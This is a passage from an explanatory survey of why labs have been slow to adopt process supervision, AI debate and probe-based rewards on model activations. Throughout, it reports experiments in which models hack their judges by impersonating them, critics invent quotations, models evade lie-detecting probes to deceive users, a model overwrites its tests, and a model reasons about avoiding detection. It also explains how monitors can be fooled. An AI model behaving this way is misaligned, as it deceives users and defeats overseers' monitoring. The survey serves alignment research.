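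Rewarding models for their reasoning does not always lead them to hide misbehaviour. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for reasoning that carries information about their final output. The reward uses no labels and no monitor, so the model has no monitor to deceive. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, in one case because of training against a monitor. Monitoring improved for all three.

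Leaving the reasoning unscored may not keep it monitorable indefinitely either. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning. Better base models can also solve more problems without writing any reasoning. OpenAI measured these abilities as rough indicators and expects monitoring to become harder as models improve. A lab that expects this too has more reason to avoid putting additional pressure on the reasoning, even if that only delays the loss of monitorability.

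This concern can explain some restraint since late 2024, when OpenAI said on releasing o1 that it did not want to train the model's hidden reasoning to comply with its policies. It does not explain what labs did in 2023, before they had such models to monitor. It is also a poor explanation for DeepSeek's choices, since the company did not mention monitoring among its reasons for rejecting PRMs and was willing to reward R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language.

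### How much of the delay do labels explain?

Before 2023, a lack of step labels was a serious obstacle to process supervision, because a lab that wanted to try it had to create the data first. For mathematics, that obstacle became much smaller in 2023, when OpenAI published PRM800K, and shrank further when Math-Shepherd appeared later that year. After consideration, DeepSeek rejected PRMs in January 2025, about 13 months after Math-Shepherd. That was roughly as long as a large developer might need to try a new method, given that Meta took 14 months to adopt DPO.

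The newest methods are too recent to judge this way. If a lab took as long to adopt TIPS as Meta took to adopt DPO, it would first report using it around November 2027. A sudden increase in process supervision before then would suggest that label quality had mattered more than it now seems. That evidence would be ambiguous, though, because the new PRMs appear to be both better and cheaper rewards.

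Annotation probably still matters in areas such as law, medicine and long agent tasks, which have no dataset comparable to PRM800K. Experts in these areas would have to agree on what counts as a step before they could label one, so part of the apparent difficulty of labelling comes from process supervision itself.

For mathematics, poor training results explain more of the delay than a lack of labels does. Until PURE, standard training on a PRM could leave a model worse than it started. Even when training succeeded, the gain over using answer checks was mostly 1 to 5 points, and all of these experiments used fairly small models. Answer checks were simpler and already worked well, so labs had little reason to maintain a second model for such a gain.

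The benchmarks may have made that gain look smaller than it was. Almost all later comparisons of trained models count only final answers. A lab could therefore have concluded that step scores were not worth the effort without measuring the sounder reasoning that Uesato and colleagues found.

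## Was debate held back by infrastructure or by its results?

The evidence for debate was much weaker than the evidence for process supervision, and it stayed weak for much longer. OpenAI researchers proposed debate in 2018, but the first good evidence that debate training resists reward hacking better than ordinary AI feedback came in August 2026. If infrastructure held debate back, it probably did so by delaying that evidence.

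### How honest argument is meant to win

In the game that Irving and colleagues propose, two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements to the judge. Neither model has to defend a wrong answer, and they may both give the same answer. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below 1,000. The answer is 168, but debater A says 170. A must then say how many of the 170 lie below 500 and how many lie above. At least one of these two counts has to be wrong, because two correct counts would add up to 168. Debater B picks out a wrong count, and A must split that half again. After about ten splits only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. A range of a million numbers would take about 20 splits, so a short debate can settle a question that the judge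 could never work through alone.

For a debate with one statement and one reply, an answer is right if

there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, the judge accepts the answer after reading x and y

A model trained only on a judge's approval has to find a statement the judge accepts. In debate, the statement also has to survive every reply the opponent could make, and each further round repeats both requirements. With perfect play and enough rounds, a judge who can do only quick calculations could settle any problem in a very large class called PSPACE, which includes finding the best move in many board games. Without an opponent, the same judge could settle only problems whose solutions are quick to check.

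This result assumes ideal debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes. The only experiment in the 2018 paper used handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels of each digit. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% when an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing them.

Irving and colleagues also foresaw several obstacles. Debating might need more model capacity than knowing the answer, which would make debate-trained models weaker and labs less likely to use the method. Judges might believe whatever they wanted to believe. Training might also go in circles, because once both models had learned to be honest, they could forget how to expose lies, and one could then win by lying again.

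### Mixed results before 2026

Early tests mostly measured whether reading a debate helps a judge, without training the debaters. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, showed people arguments for a right and a wrong answer to a question about a story, along with rebuttals by professional writers. The judges could look at the story for a limited time. When they had only a weak incentive to abstain, they chose correctly 72.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for judges who saw the same quotations from the story but no arguments. The difference was not statistically significant, but it gave no sign that debate helped.

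Results improved when the judges could not read the story. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer that may be wrong. When people argued, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancy. When AI models argued, the figures were 78% and 80%, so debate brought no gain. AI debaters did better in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), where model judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%.

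In both of these studies, the debaters had read a text that the judge had not. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that some of the gain may therefore come from debaters finding relevant quotations rather than from better checking of arguments. A lab's judge can usually see the whole answer but may not be able to tell whether it is right. Rahman and colleagues (2025) came closer to this situation in a later test, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They found that debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it at about 60%.

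Training experiments were rare. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to win debates about hidden stories, which raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training a lone consultant to be persuasive brought no such gain. Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* shows that Anthropic had also worked on debate, so leading labs had not overlooked the idea. But by the end of 2024 the evidence consisted of some failures, some gains that depended on hidden texts, and one small improvement from training, which made a weak case for changing how a lab trains its main assistant.

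### Google DeepMind's training experiment

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the case. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 67% of the problems itself and did not change during training. The larger model started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The problems had known answers, but in the debate and RLAIF runs the researchers used the answers only to measure what the judge missed.

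In the main version of debate, the model first writes a solution, then acts as a critic and writes a short critique of it. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. If six of the eight votes accept the answer, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Reinforcement learning updates the same model on both roles. In the RLAIF runs used for comparison, the judge saw only the solution.

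| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone (RLAIF) | 72.6% | falls |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% | stays about level |
| Automatic answer check | 77.3% | stays about level |

Debate therefore closed (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the gap between AI feedback and perfect feedback. The gain of about 2 points is modest, and these figures come from only four debate runs, three RLAIF runs and one run with answer checks. The paper's 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak is too high, because the calculation treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent.

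The difference after the peak matters more. Kenton and colleagues tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for guessing:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of right answers the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the same for wrong answers. Suppose that 70 of 100 answers are right. At first the judge accepts 65 of the right ones and 10 of the 30 wrong ones, which gives a coefficient of 0.63. Later it accepts 68 right ones and 25 wrong ones. The average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.93 and the coefficient drops to 0.25, although the model solves no more problems than before.

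In the RLAIF runs, the model learned to add comments that posed as the judge or the critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its answers when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's own explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Under debate, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer and the model did not learn this impersonation. For a task with no answer key, this stability would be worth more than the 2 points, because a lab using RLAIF would see only the rising reward and would not know when to stop.

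Debate also helped when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the model learned to fool this judge sooner. With a critique and a rebuttal from the solver, accuracy was nearly as high as in ordinary debate with the stronger judge. In another test, they instructed the solver to give wrong answers. It learned during training to ignore the instruction, because solving the problem was the easier way to win.

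However, the method only worked after some balancing. In early runs without a length limit, the critic exploited the judge's preference for long text, writing longer and longer critiques and winning almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, add that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake properly. The researchers think a debate without such restrictions will, by default, end with the critic hacking the judge.

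### Does the critic have to be honest?

*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller project that got the result Kenton and colleagues avoided. The project trained an openly available 30-billion-parameter model to debate solutions to mathematics problems in front of a weaker judge. The critic learned to attack every solution, right or wrong, in harsh, emotional language. When it had two turns, it often praised the solution in the first and condemned it in the second, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

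The solver still improved, and it finished above a model trained without a critic. Harsh critiques need not prevent this, because the training compared each solution's score only with the average for the same problem. Suppose a right solution scores 0.9 and a wrong one 0.3. The average is 0.6, so they get credits of +0.3 and −0.3. If harsh critiques push the scores down to 0.3 and 0.1, the credits are +0.1 and −0.1. The signal is weaker but still favours the right solution. It would fail if the critic persuaded the judge equally well against both solutions. The published comparison comes from a single run of each method, and Wells and colleagues say they put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the baseline.

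Kenton and colleagues suggest that the setting explains part of the difference. The model Wells and colleagues used could already solve most of the problems, so they cut its reasoning short to leave room for improvement. In the Google DeepMind runs, the model still had to learn both to solve the problems and to criticise solutions. Even there, the critic mixed valid objections with complaints about wording, bold type and capital letters.

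Researchers still disagree about whether the critic needs training at all. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* imitates training by generating many solutions and critiques, then selecting those the judge scores highest. On 28 hard problems in programming, logic and formal proof, adding a critic usually made the selected solutions more accurate. Selecting the best critiques as well added almost no further accuracy. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary runs that a critic that did not learn alongside the solver performed similarly to or worse than RLAIF. Both findings may be correct, because choosing the best of ten or twenty answers puts much less pressure on a critic than thousands of training updates do, and a solver may need that many updates to learn what a fixed critic misses.

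The answer affects how much work it takes to adopt debate. If a fixed critic is enough, a lab can add one to its existing LLM judge with little more than a second prompt. If both sides have to learn, the lab also has to keep two opposed roles balanced.

Elasky and colleagues offer an inexpensive test for when a critic is worth adding. They tried five pairs of stronger and weaker models on programming and logic problems, without training. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs, reducing how often the judge approved wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points, and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a lab could measure both conditions before any training.

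*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to worry further about the judge. It studies a learner that sees only verdicts on debates, never the right answers. Some problems that take d mistakes to learn from a perfect judge can take about d × k mistakes if the judge gives k wrong verdicts. If d is 5 and k is 20, that is about 100 mistakes. A learner shown the answers themselves, 20 of them wrong, might make about 35 mistakes on a problem of similar difficulty, though both figures ignore constant factors. These are worst cases in an abstract model, but they suggest that an occasional misjudged debate could do more damage than an occasional wrong label.

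### Do people make better judges than models?

In October 2026 a large experiment found that debate helped human judges more reliably than AI judges (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*). Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about little-known technology, such as supersonic airliners. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while talking to a single consultant did not improve it. Among groups of people who voted after a debate, those whose votes were weighted by confidence did best, at 65.3%.

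Model judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, though the fall was not quite statistically significant. Models that start at 85% have less room to improve than people who start at 41%, so the comparison somewhat favors the human judges. Still, Claude Sonnet 4's fall is a warning for labs that plan to use a model as the judge, even though it might be due to chance.

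This does not contradict the Google DeepMind result. Carro and colleagues measured single verdicts by judges on fixed debates and did not train any models. Training can tolerate many wrong verdicts if better solutions still score higher on average, as they did for Wells and colleagues. The tasks also differ, since a judge can check a step in a calculation but has to decide which debater to believe about an unfamiliar technology. Most tasks for which labs would want debate, such as assessing open-ended research, are probably harder to check than mathematics.

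Debate also has competitors that use much the same infrastructure. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked two models to work out together where they disagreed, and allowed either to change its mind. On very difficult academic questions, weaker judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. The method assumes that both models are trying to find the truth, an assumption debate is supposed to make unnecessary. A lab could still reasonably prefer it for models it already trusts, for reasons unrelated to past spending.

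### What would debate cost a lab?

Debate experiments are cheap by a large lab's standards. Wells and colleagues ran 512 debates in each training step on a hosted service, at about $2.50 a step, or $250 for a run of 100 steps. They estimate that a larger or newer model could easily cost ten times as much. Even then, a thousand runs at $2,500 each would cost $2.5 million, or 0.05% of what Denain and Wu estimate OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. Arcadia Alignment's selection method cost much more, about $500 per problem, because each problem took some 52,500 calls to a commercial model.

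Training a flagship model this way would be a bigger commitment. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. If progress depended only on these two factors, reaching the same point would take eight times as many steps. Real training is rarely that simple, and they do not report the total cost, but they do list slower training as a drawback. Every debate also requires a critique that the user will never see. If a training stage normally costs $50 million, even doubling that cost would add $50 million for each new model.

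A new lab would face these burdens too, so they are a poor example of lock-in. A lab could accept them for tasks where RLAIF fails badly and still reject them where a program can check the answer.

Although debate needs two debaters, a lab would not have to discard its training system to use it. Kenton and colleagues pick one turn in each debate at random, generate several versions of it, continue the debate from each one to the end and compare the scores. Everything before that turn serves as the prompt. For the critic, this is almost the same as ordinary reinforcement learning, with a question and a solution as the prompt and a critique as the answer. For the solver, the reward function also has to get a critique from the current model before it calls the judge. This takes extra engineering, and Kenton and colleagues mention the added complexity.

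Using one model for both roles saves memory, though learning one role may interfere with the other. Separate models would avoid the interference but double the memory needed.

### Existing LLM judges can serve debate

The judge is the component that debate shares most directly with current methods. Kenton and colleagues used a publicly available model with a new prompt as their judge. Elasky and colleagues treat debate as the last in a series of AI-feedback methods that show the judge progressively more, first only an answer, then a defence of it, and finally an independent critique. A lab that has learned to prompt LLM judges, measure their biases and run them at scale for RLAIF or rubrics therefore already has much of what debate needs.

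Irving and colleagues had already planned for something similar in their 2018 proposal. They expected human time to be scarce and suggested training a model to predict human verdicts, as in RLHF, so that it could judge most of the debates. A lab's old reward models would need retraining for this, since they learned to score answers rather than arguments, but the lab would know how to build the new model.

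Comparisons between answers are less useful. In a preliminary experiment, Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions and rewarded the one it preferred, much as RLHF raters choose between two answers. The model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw a single solution, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness.

Debates judged by people would need a different workforce. Parrish and colleagues hired 32 judges and kept the better half after a trial. Those judges typically spent about four minutes on a debate, with a little over a minute on the first arguments, nearly a minute on the rebuttals and two minutes on the story. A run like that of Wells and colleagues contains 51,200 debates. At four minutes each and $60 an hour, people would need about 3,400 hours to judge them all, at a cost of roughly $205,000. The whole run cost $250 with an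 AI judge. Having people judge 5,000 debates and training a model to predict the rest would reduce the cost of human judging to about $20,000, well below the price of a small preference-data contract.

Finding skilled judges may be harder than paying them. Michael and colleagues found that their best two judges were right in all 36 human debates they judged, and that everyone in the better half was right at least 90% of the time, compared with an overall average of 84%. A good judge has to follow an argument through several turns and resist confident language. A rater who chooses quickly and consistently between two stories may not be good at this, so a lab would need new tests to find suitable people.

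Even excellent human judges would be too slow for long tasks. Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that one attempt by an AI agent can run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. They therefore expect AI models to judge most training, while people design the rules of the debate and audit the results. If they are right, a shortage of human judges matters less for debate's future than it would have in 2018.

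### A safety reason for caution

As Irving and colleagues themselves warned, training a model to win arguments could also make it better at misleading people. In the Google DeepMind runs with the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations or falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. The same model plays the solver, which is the part a lab would release.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie. They compare it to a determined defence lawyer, and they plan to keep only the solver's first answer after training. That plan is reasonable if the critic's habits do not carry over to the solver, but the experiment did not test this. Kenton and colleagues leave the effect of debate training on deception and scheming to future work.

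Avoiding debate does not avoid training for persuasion. A model trained by RLAIF, which labs already use, learned to impersonate its judge without any debate. None of the debate studies described here mentions a lab that rejected the method on safety grounds, and both Google DeepMind and Anthropic have worked on it. Concern about persuasion could still delay the use of debate in a released model. Using separate models for the two roles would be one way to reduce the risk.

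### Would better infrastructure have brought the evidence sooner?

For the first few years, debate was held back mainly by weak models. In 2018 language models could hardly hold a conversation, which is why Irving and colleagues tested debate on images. In the 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, human debaters argued well enough to help a judge but AI debaters did not, and better software or more raters would not have changed that.

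Missing tools are a more plausible explanation for 2023 to 2025. Public libraries for training several models together began to appear only in 2025, and academics without a lab's engineers might well have chosen an easier subject. But Anthropic and Google had their own engineers and models, and Google DeepMind had used self-play to train its Go programs years before. Arnesen and colleagues used a form of DPO, which needs no elaborate software. The lack of public tools probably reduced the number of experiments without preventing the important ones.

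Wells and colleagues also describe a longer-lasting shortage of problems that have easy-to-score answers and leave current models room to improve. Developers have already trained heavily on many of the suitable collections. The existing benchmarks push debate research towards mathematics and programming, where labs have least reason to use debate because automatic checks work better. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the answer checker beat debate by 2.6 points.

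Unstable training also held debate back, and would have done so in a new lab as much as in an old one. The critics in both 2026 training projects exploited their judges until someone restricted the critics, and only Kenton and colleagues have published a restriction that worked. They needed several rounds of adjustment to get there, on tasks where they could check the true answers. A lab without those answers might not notice that its critic had begun to win by bluffing.

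None of these studies reports that a lab has used debate to train a released model. Kenton and colleagues present their work as research and plan to move on to tasks without clear answers. It is too early to conclude much from the lack of reports. If labs took as long to report using debate as Mistral and Meta took to report using DPO, the first reports would come between April and October 2027. Debate is also harder to adopt than DPO, so even a lab with nothing invested in RLHF might take somewhat longer.

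## What stands in the way of training on a model's internal signals?

Debate and process supervision both score the text a model writes. A model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads and writes, sometimes hold information that is missing from its text, and a probe can turn that information into a score. Goodfire, a startup that studies the inner workings of neural networks, published one of the fullest demonstrations of this in February 2026. Much of the argument since then has been about safety, because a model trained to satisfy a detector may learn to evade it. The model would then still misbehave, and the detector would no longer catch it.

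### From activations to a reward

To train a probe, developers collect examples that someone has labelled, such as truthful and deceptive answers. They run the model over each example, record the activations at a chosen layer, and fit a small classifier to them. The simplest kind is

P(deceptive) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + c)))

The h values are the activations, and fitting the probe determines the weights w and the constant c. A real layer has thousands of activations, but suppose there are only two, with values 2 and 1, weights 1.5 and −0.5, and a constant of −1. The sum is 1.5, which the probe converts to an 82% chance that the answer is deceptive.

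Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built a detector of this kind from labels on about 3,000 examples. It caught between 35% and 99.8% of lies, depending on how many false alarms they allowed.

A developer can subtract such a score from the reward in reinforcement learning. An ordinary reward model is similar, since it also computes a single number from a network's activations, at the last layer. But training a reward model usually changes the network as well, while training a probe does not. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) argue in *Features as Rewards*, the paper on Goodfire's experiment, that such a small classifier has less capacity to learn accidental patterns in its labels.

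### Goodfire's experiment

The experiment tried to reduce hallucinations, false claims that a model states as fact, in Google's openly available Gemma-3-12B. Suppose Gemma writes a long answer about Marie Curie and gives her year of birth as 1871, when it was 1867. Training then works as follows:

1. One probe finds the separate factual claims in the answer, and a second estimates how likely each is to be false.
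2. When the second probe flags the date, Gemma sees the claim again in a separate context. It chooses to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a suitable reply.
3. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads the reply. A third probe scores retractions from this copy's activations, and a fourth scores corrections.
4. The original Gemma also acts as an ordinary LLM judge and scores whether the reply is legible and on topic. The reward is the product of all three scores.

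If the probe scores the corrected date 0.8 and the judge scores the reply 0.9 for legibility and 1.0 for staying on topic, the reward is the product of the three, 0.72. An unreadable reply therefore gets almost no reward, even if the probe scores it highly. Admitting doubt is easier than finding the right date, so the researchers also pushed the model towards a ratio of 60 corrections to 40 retractions.

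All four probes learned from labels made by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, which searched the web to check the claims. The questions came from an existing set of about 20,000, and Goodfire held back 999 of them for testing.

### Where the 58% came from

On the test questions, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma. Prasad and colleagues divide the reduction into three parts.

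| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims in the first place | 10 |
| Corrections placed in the text make the rest of the answer more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions resolve the errors they address | 13 |

If the original model made 100 false claims, the trained model would make 42, but only with the probes running while it writes and selecting the best of 32 versions of each reply. Using the trained model without the probes would eliminate only 10 of the 100.

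Much of the largest part of the reduction does not depend on training either. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's web summary of the paper, reports that inserting corrections into the text gave a 24.9% reduction of this second kind even with the untrained Gemma. Overall, probes and inserted corrections gave a reduction of about 31% with the untrained model, so roughly half of the headline result needs no reinforcement learning on probe scores.

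The trained model made nearly as many checkable claims per answer as before (63.4 versus 63.6), so its improvement did not come from making far fewer claims. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. Scores on most standard tests barely changed, though the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. One weakness is that Gemini both supplied the labels and graded the final results, so a model that had learned Gemini's mistakes would get credit for them. The researchers checked samples by hand to limit this risk.

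Prasad and colleagues also compared the probes with an LLM judge at choosing among 256 replies from the untrained model. Choosing by the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than choosing by the scores out of ten that Gemma gave its own replies. Gemma's activations evidently contained a better ranking than its scores did, so for a model of this size the probes did more than reproduce its own judgment with less compute.

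### A cheap reward that needs an expensive grader

Scoring the first 300 training steps with Gemini and web search would have cost an estimated $344,064. Scoring them with probes cost about $3,818, or one ninetieth as much, excluding the one-time cost of the labels used to train the probes. If those labels had cost $50,000, for example, Gemini with web search would still have cost about six times as much as probes over this short run, and the saving would have grown with every further step.

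A large lab could afford either bill, since even the larger one, $344,064, is less than the small preference-data contract that Lambert describes. The difference matters more in a longer training run. At the same cost per step, the 10,400 steps that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero would cost about $11.9 million with Gemini and $132,000 with probes.

The experiment also used many tools that labs already have. Its labels came from an LLM judge with a search tool, another LLM judge graded legibility and relevance, and training used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A lab that has spent heavily on graders is therefore better equipped to train probes than one that has not.

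RLHF software that penalizes drift from the starting model already runs a frozen copy of that model on every answer, and could save the copy's activations at the same time. Teams that have dropped the penalty would have to start running the copy again.

### Using a model's internals to repair its training data

Goodfire has also applied interpretability, the study of what a model's internal numbers represent, to preference data. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many separate features that people can often name. They look for features that differ consistently between preferred and rejected answers, because the model is likely to learn these. A developer can then decide which of them the model should learn.

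Suppose raters compare two equally good stories about the bear and the seal, and tend to pick the more cheerful one. The data imply a reward of 1.4 for the cheerful story and 1.0 for the plain one. Under the formula behind DPO, with β at 0.1, training multiplies the cheerful story's odds against the plain one by exp(0.4/0.1), or about 55. If nobody wanted a more cheerful model, the developer can correct the reward:

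new reward = reward − λ × concept score

With a cheerfulness score of 0.8 for the first story and zero for the second, setting λ to 0.5 removes the whole difference. Bhalla and colleagues describe three other ways to get a similar effect:

- They can remove the data in which the concept explains the raters' choice.
- They can add an instruction such as "be cheerful" during training and drop it afterwards, so that the model attributes the cheerfulness to the instruction.
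- They can push the activations towards cheerfulness during training, which leaves the model less reason to learn it.

To test these methods, they altered 5% of the prompts in two training sets so that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model would learn an unwanted trait, such as overconfidence or formality. All four methods substantially reduced the traits, but removing individual words from the data was less reliable for traits that affect a whole answer.

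Real preference data contained problems too. Bhalla and colleagues found that preference training on Dolci, a widely used public dataset, made a model easier to talk out of its safeguards. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes a similar problem in the open model OLMo 2 7B, which began to comply with harmful requests it had previously refused. Probes identified the training examples responsible, and retraining without those examples significantly reduced the behaviour.

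Anthropic has trained Claude to describe its own activations in words. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, these descriptions helped researchers find the training data responsible.

Using internals this way makes existing preference data more valuable, which gives a lab with a large collection a strong reason to do it. Filtering the data, adding an instruction or steering the activations also puts much less pressure on the detector than correcting the reward does, because only the corrected reward rewards the model for a low reading.

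### How a model could escape its detector

Putting a probe in the reward removes that protection. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, value probes as training signals because they can reward a good internal process as well as a good answer. They also state the main objection, which is that a monitor may stop being reliable once it becomes a training target, an instance of Goodhart's law. Researchers have the same worry about penalising a model's written reasoning.

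A model trained against a lie-detecting probe can evade it in two ways. It can change its activations so that the probe no longer detects when it deceives people. Or it can keep its activations as they are and find particular lies that the probe misses, which is ordinary reward hacking.

Cundy and Gleave tested the danger with 65,000 questions whose answers could be true or deceptive. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks its AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened. Simulated raters preferred a lie unless the detector exposed it. An undetected lie was worth 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a share t of lies at random, lying earns on average

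2 × (1 − t) − 1 × t = 2 − 3t

If a model lies at random, honesty earns more reward on average whenever t is above one third. But a model that tries many answers can search for the lies that the detector misses, each of which earns a reward of 2.

In some runs with GRPO, the models evaded the detector and deceived the user more than 85% of the time. In other runs, GRPO produced honest models, provided that the detector caught enough lies or the drift penalty kept the model close enough to an honest starting point. Models trained with DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answers and explores much less, deceived the user less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. The models were small, with up to 8 billion parameters, and the experiment counted only lies that contradicted information in the prompt. Still, the results raise a concern about current practice, which has moved towards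 GRPO-style training and often omits the drift penalty.

### How good are the replies?

Goodfire's main response is to run the reward probes on the frozen original model. The reward then does not depend on the activations of the model being trained, so disguising them would not increase it. After a single training run, Prasad and colleagues ran the probes on both the original and the trained model, and the replies selected were equally good with either set of activations.

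In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics made small changes to its internal features, mostly in the late layers. This is indirect evidence that a probe on a middle layer might well survive such training, although their training didn't reward the model for evading a probe.

A model can still learn to exploit the probe's errors when the probe reads a frozen copy. Cundy and Gleave's detector also read only the original model's activations, and some of their models learned to evade it. Prasad and colleagues think their model stayed honest because getting facts right was easier than fooling the probe, but they acknowledge that further training could change this.

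Another limitation of the frozen copy is that it processes only the text the trained model has produced. This is enough for a fact such as Marie Curie's date of birth, since both models store roughly the same facts. The limitation matters more for alignment. If the trained model has acquired a hidden aim, the frozen copy does not share it, and the copy's activations may show nothing unusual. Running the probe on the frozen copy therefore protects the probe best but loses some of the benefit of looking inside the trained model.

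Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defends research in this area in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He worries more about putting a probe's score directly into the training loss than about using it as part of a reward. With the score in the loss, the algorithm can calculate exactly which changes to the activations would fool the probe, while a reward gives it less information. Nanda also warns against retraining the probe every hundred steps or so, because a model that keeps evading new probes may end up with activations that no probe can read. If the probe stays fixed, developers could probably train a new, working one afterwards. A commenter disagrees about rewards and expects a model that learns evasion through reinforcement learning to fool more probes. Nanda replies that nobody knows yet and that researchers should find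 out.

Developers could also train with some detectors and hold others back for testing. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, suggests using tools that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, during training and keeping slower ones, including AI agents that investigate a model at length, for a final check. This division is practical because a lab needs the thorough check only once before release. But McGrath calls all such solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before a lab used them on a leading model. He adds that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts, so a model that evaded one might evade several. The held-back tools would also become less independent if a lab kept adjusting its training until they gave a good result.

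Nanda replies more generally that all post-training optimises an imperfect measure, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow this for behaviour but forbid it for internals. His critics answer that a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the model's reasoning, and then its activations. They argue that training on the activations as well may leave nothing to check against. Nanda doubts that this check is worth much yet, because he knows of no lie detector he trusts.

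Some uses of probes avoid most of this dispute. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) has a probe predict how likely the model is to solve a problem, and uses the prediction only as a baseline. If the probe predicts 0.75, a correct answer gets a credit of 0.25 and a wrong one −0.75. An ordinary answer checker still decides whether the answer is correct, so fooling the probe would not get a wrong answer rewarded. *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) supplements the usual reward with a score for the quality of the model's attention patterns, so the original objection applies again.

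### Immaturity, restraint, access or sunk investment?

Adoption has been slow mostly because the method is immature. The experiments described here used models of at most 12 billion parameters, and the basic questions about evasion are still open. *Steering RL Training* set up a programming task in which a 4-billion-parameter model could overwrite the function that tested its code. The model learned to cheat within about 100 steps in every run, so the researchers could use the task to compare ways of using monitors during training. A later paper with three such tasks, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, still describes general understanding of the subject as limited. Goodfire's paper is only ten months old, and Meta took longer than that to adopt DPO, a much simpler change.

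Labs are probably also holding back deliberately. Nanda reports a common belief among safety researchers that using interpretability in training is "the most forbidden technique". Training on internal signals could teach a model to hide its thinking, and labs would then lose a way to detect misbehavior. When Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, for example, Anthropic's descriptions of its activations revealed that it was thinking about how to avoid detection.

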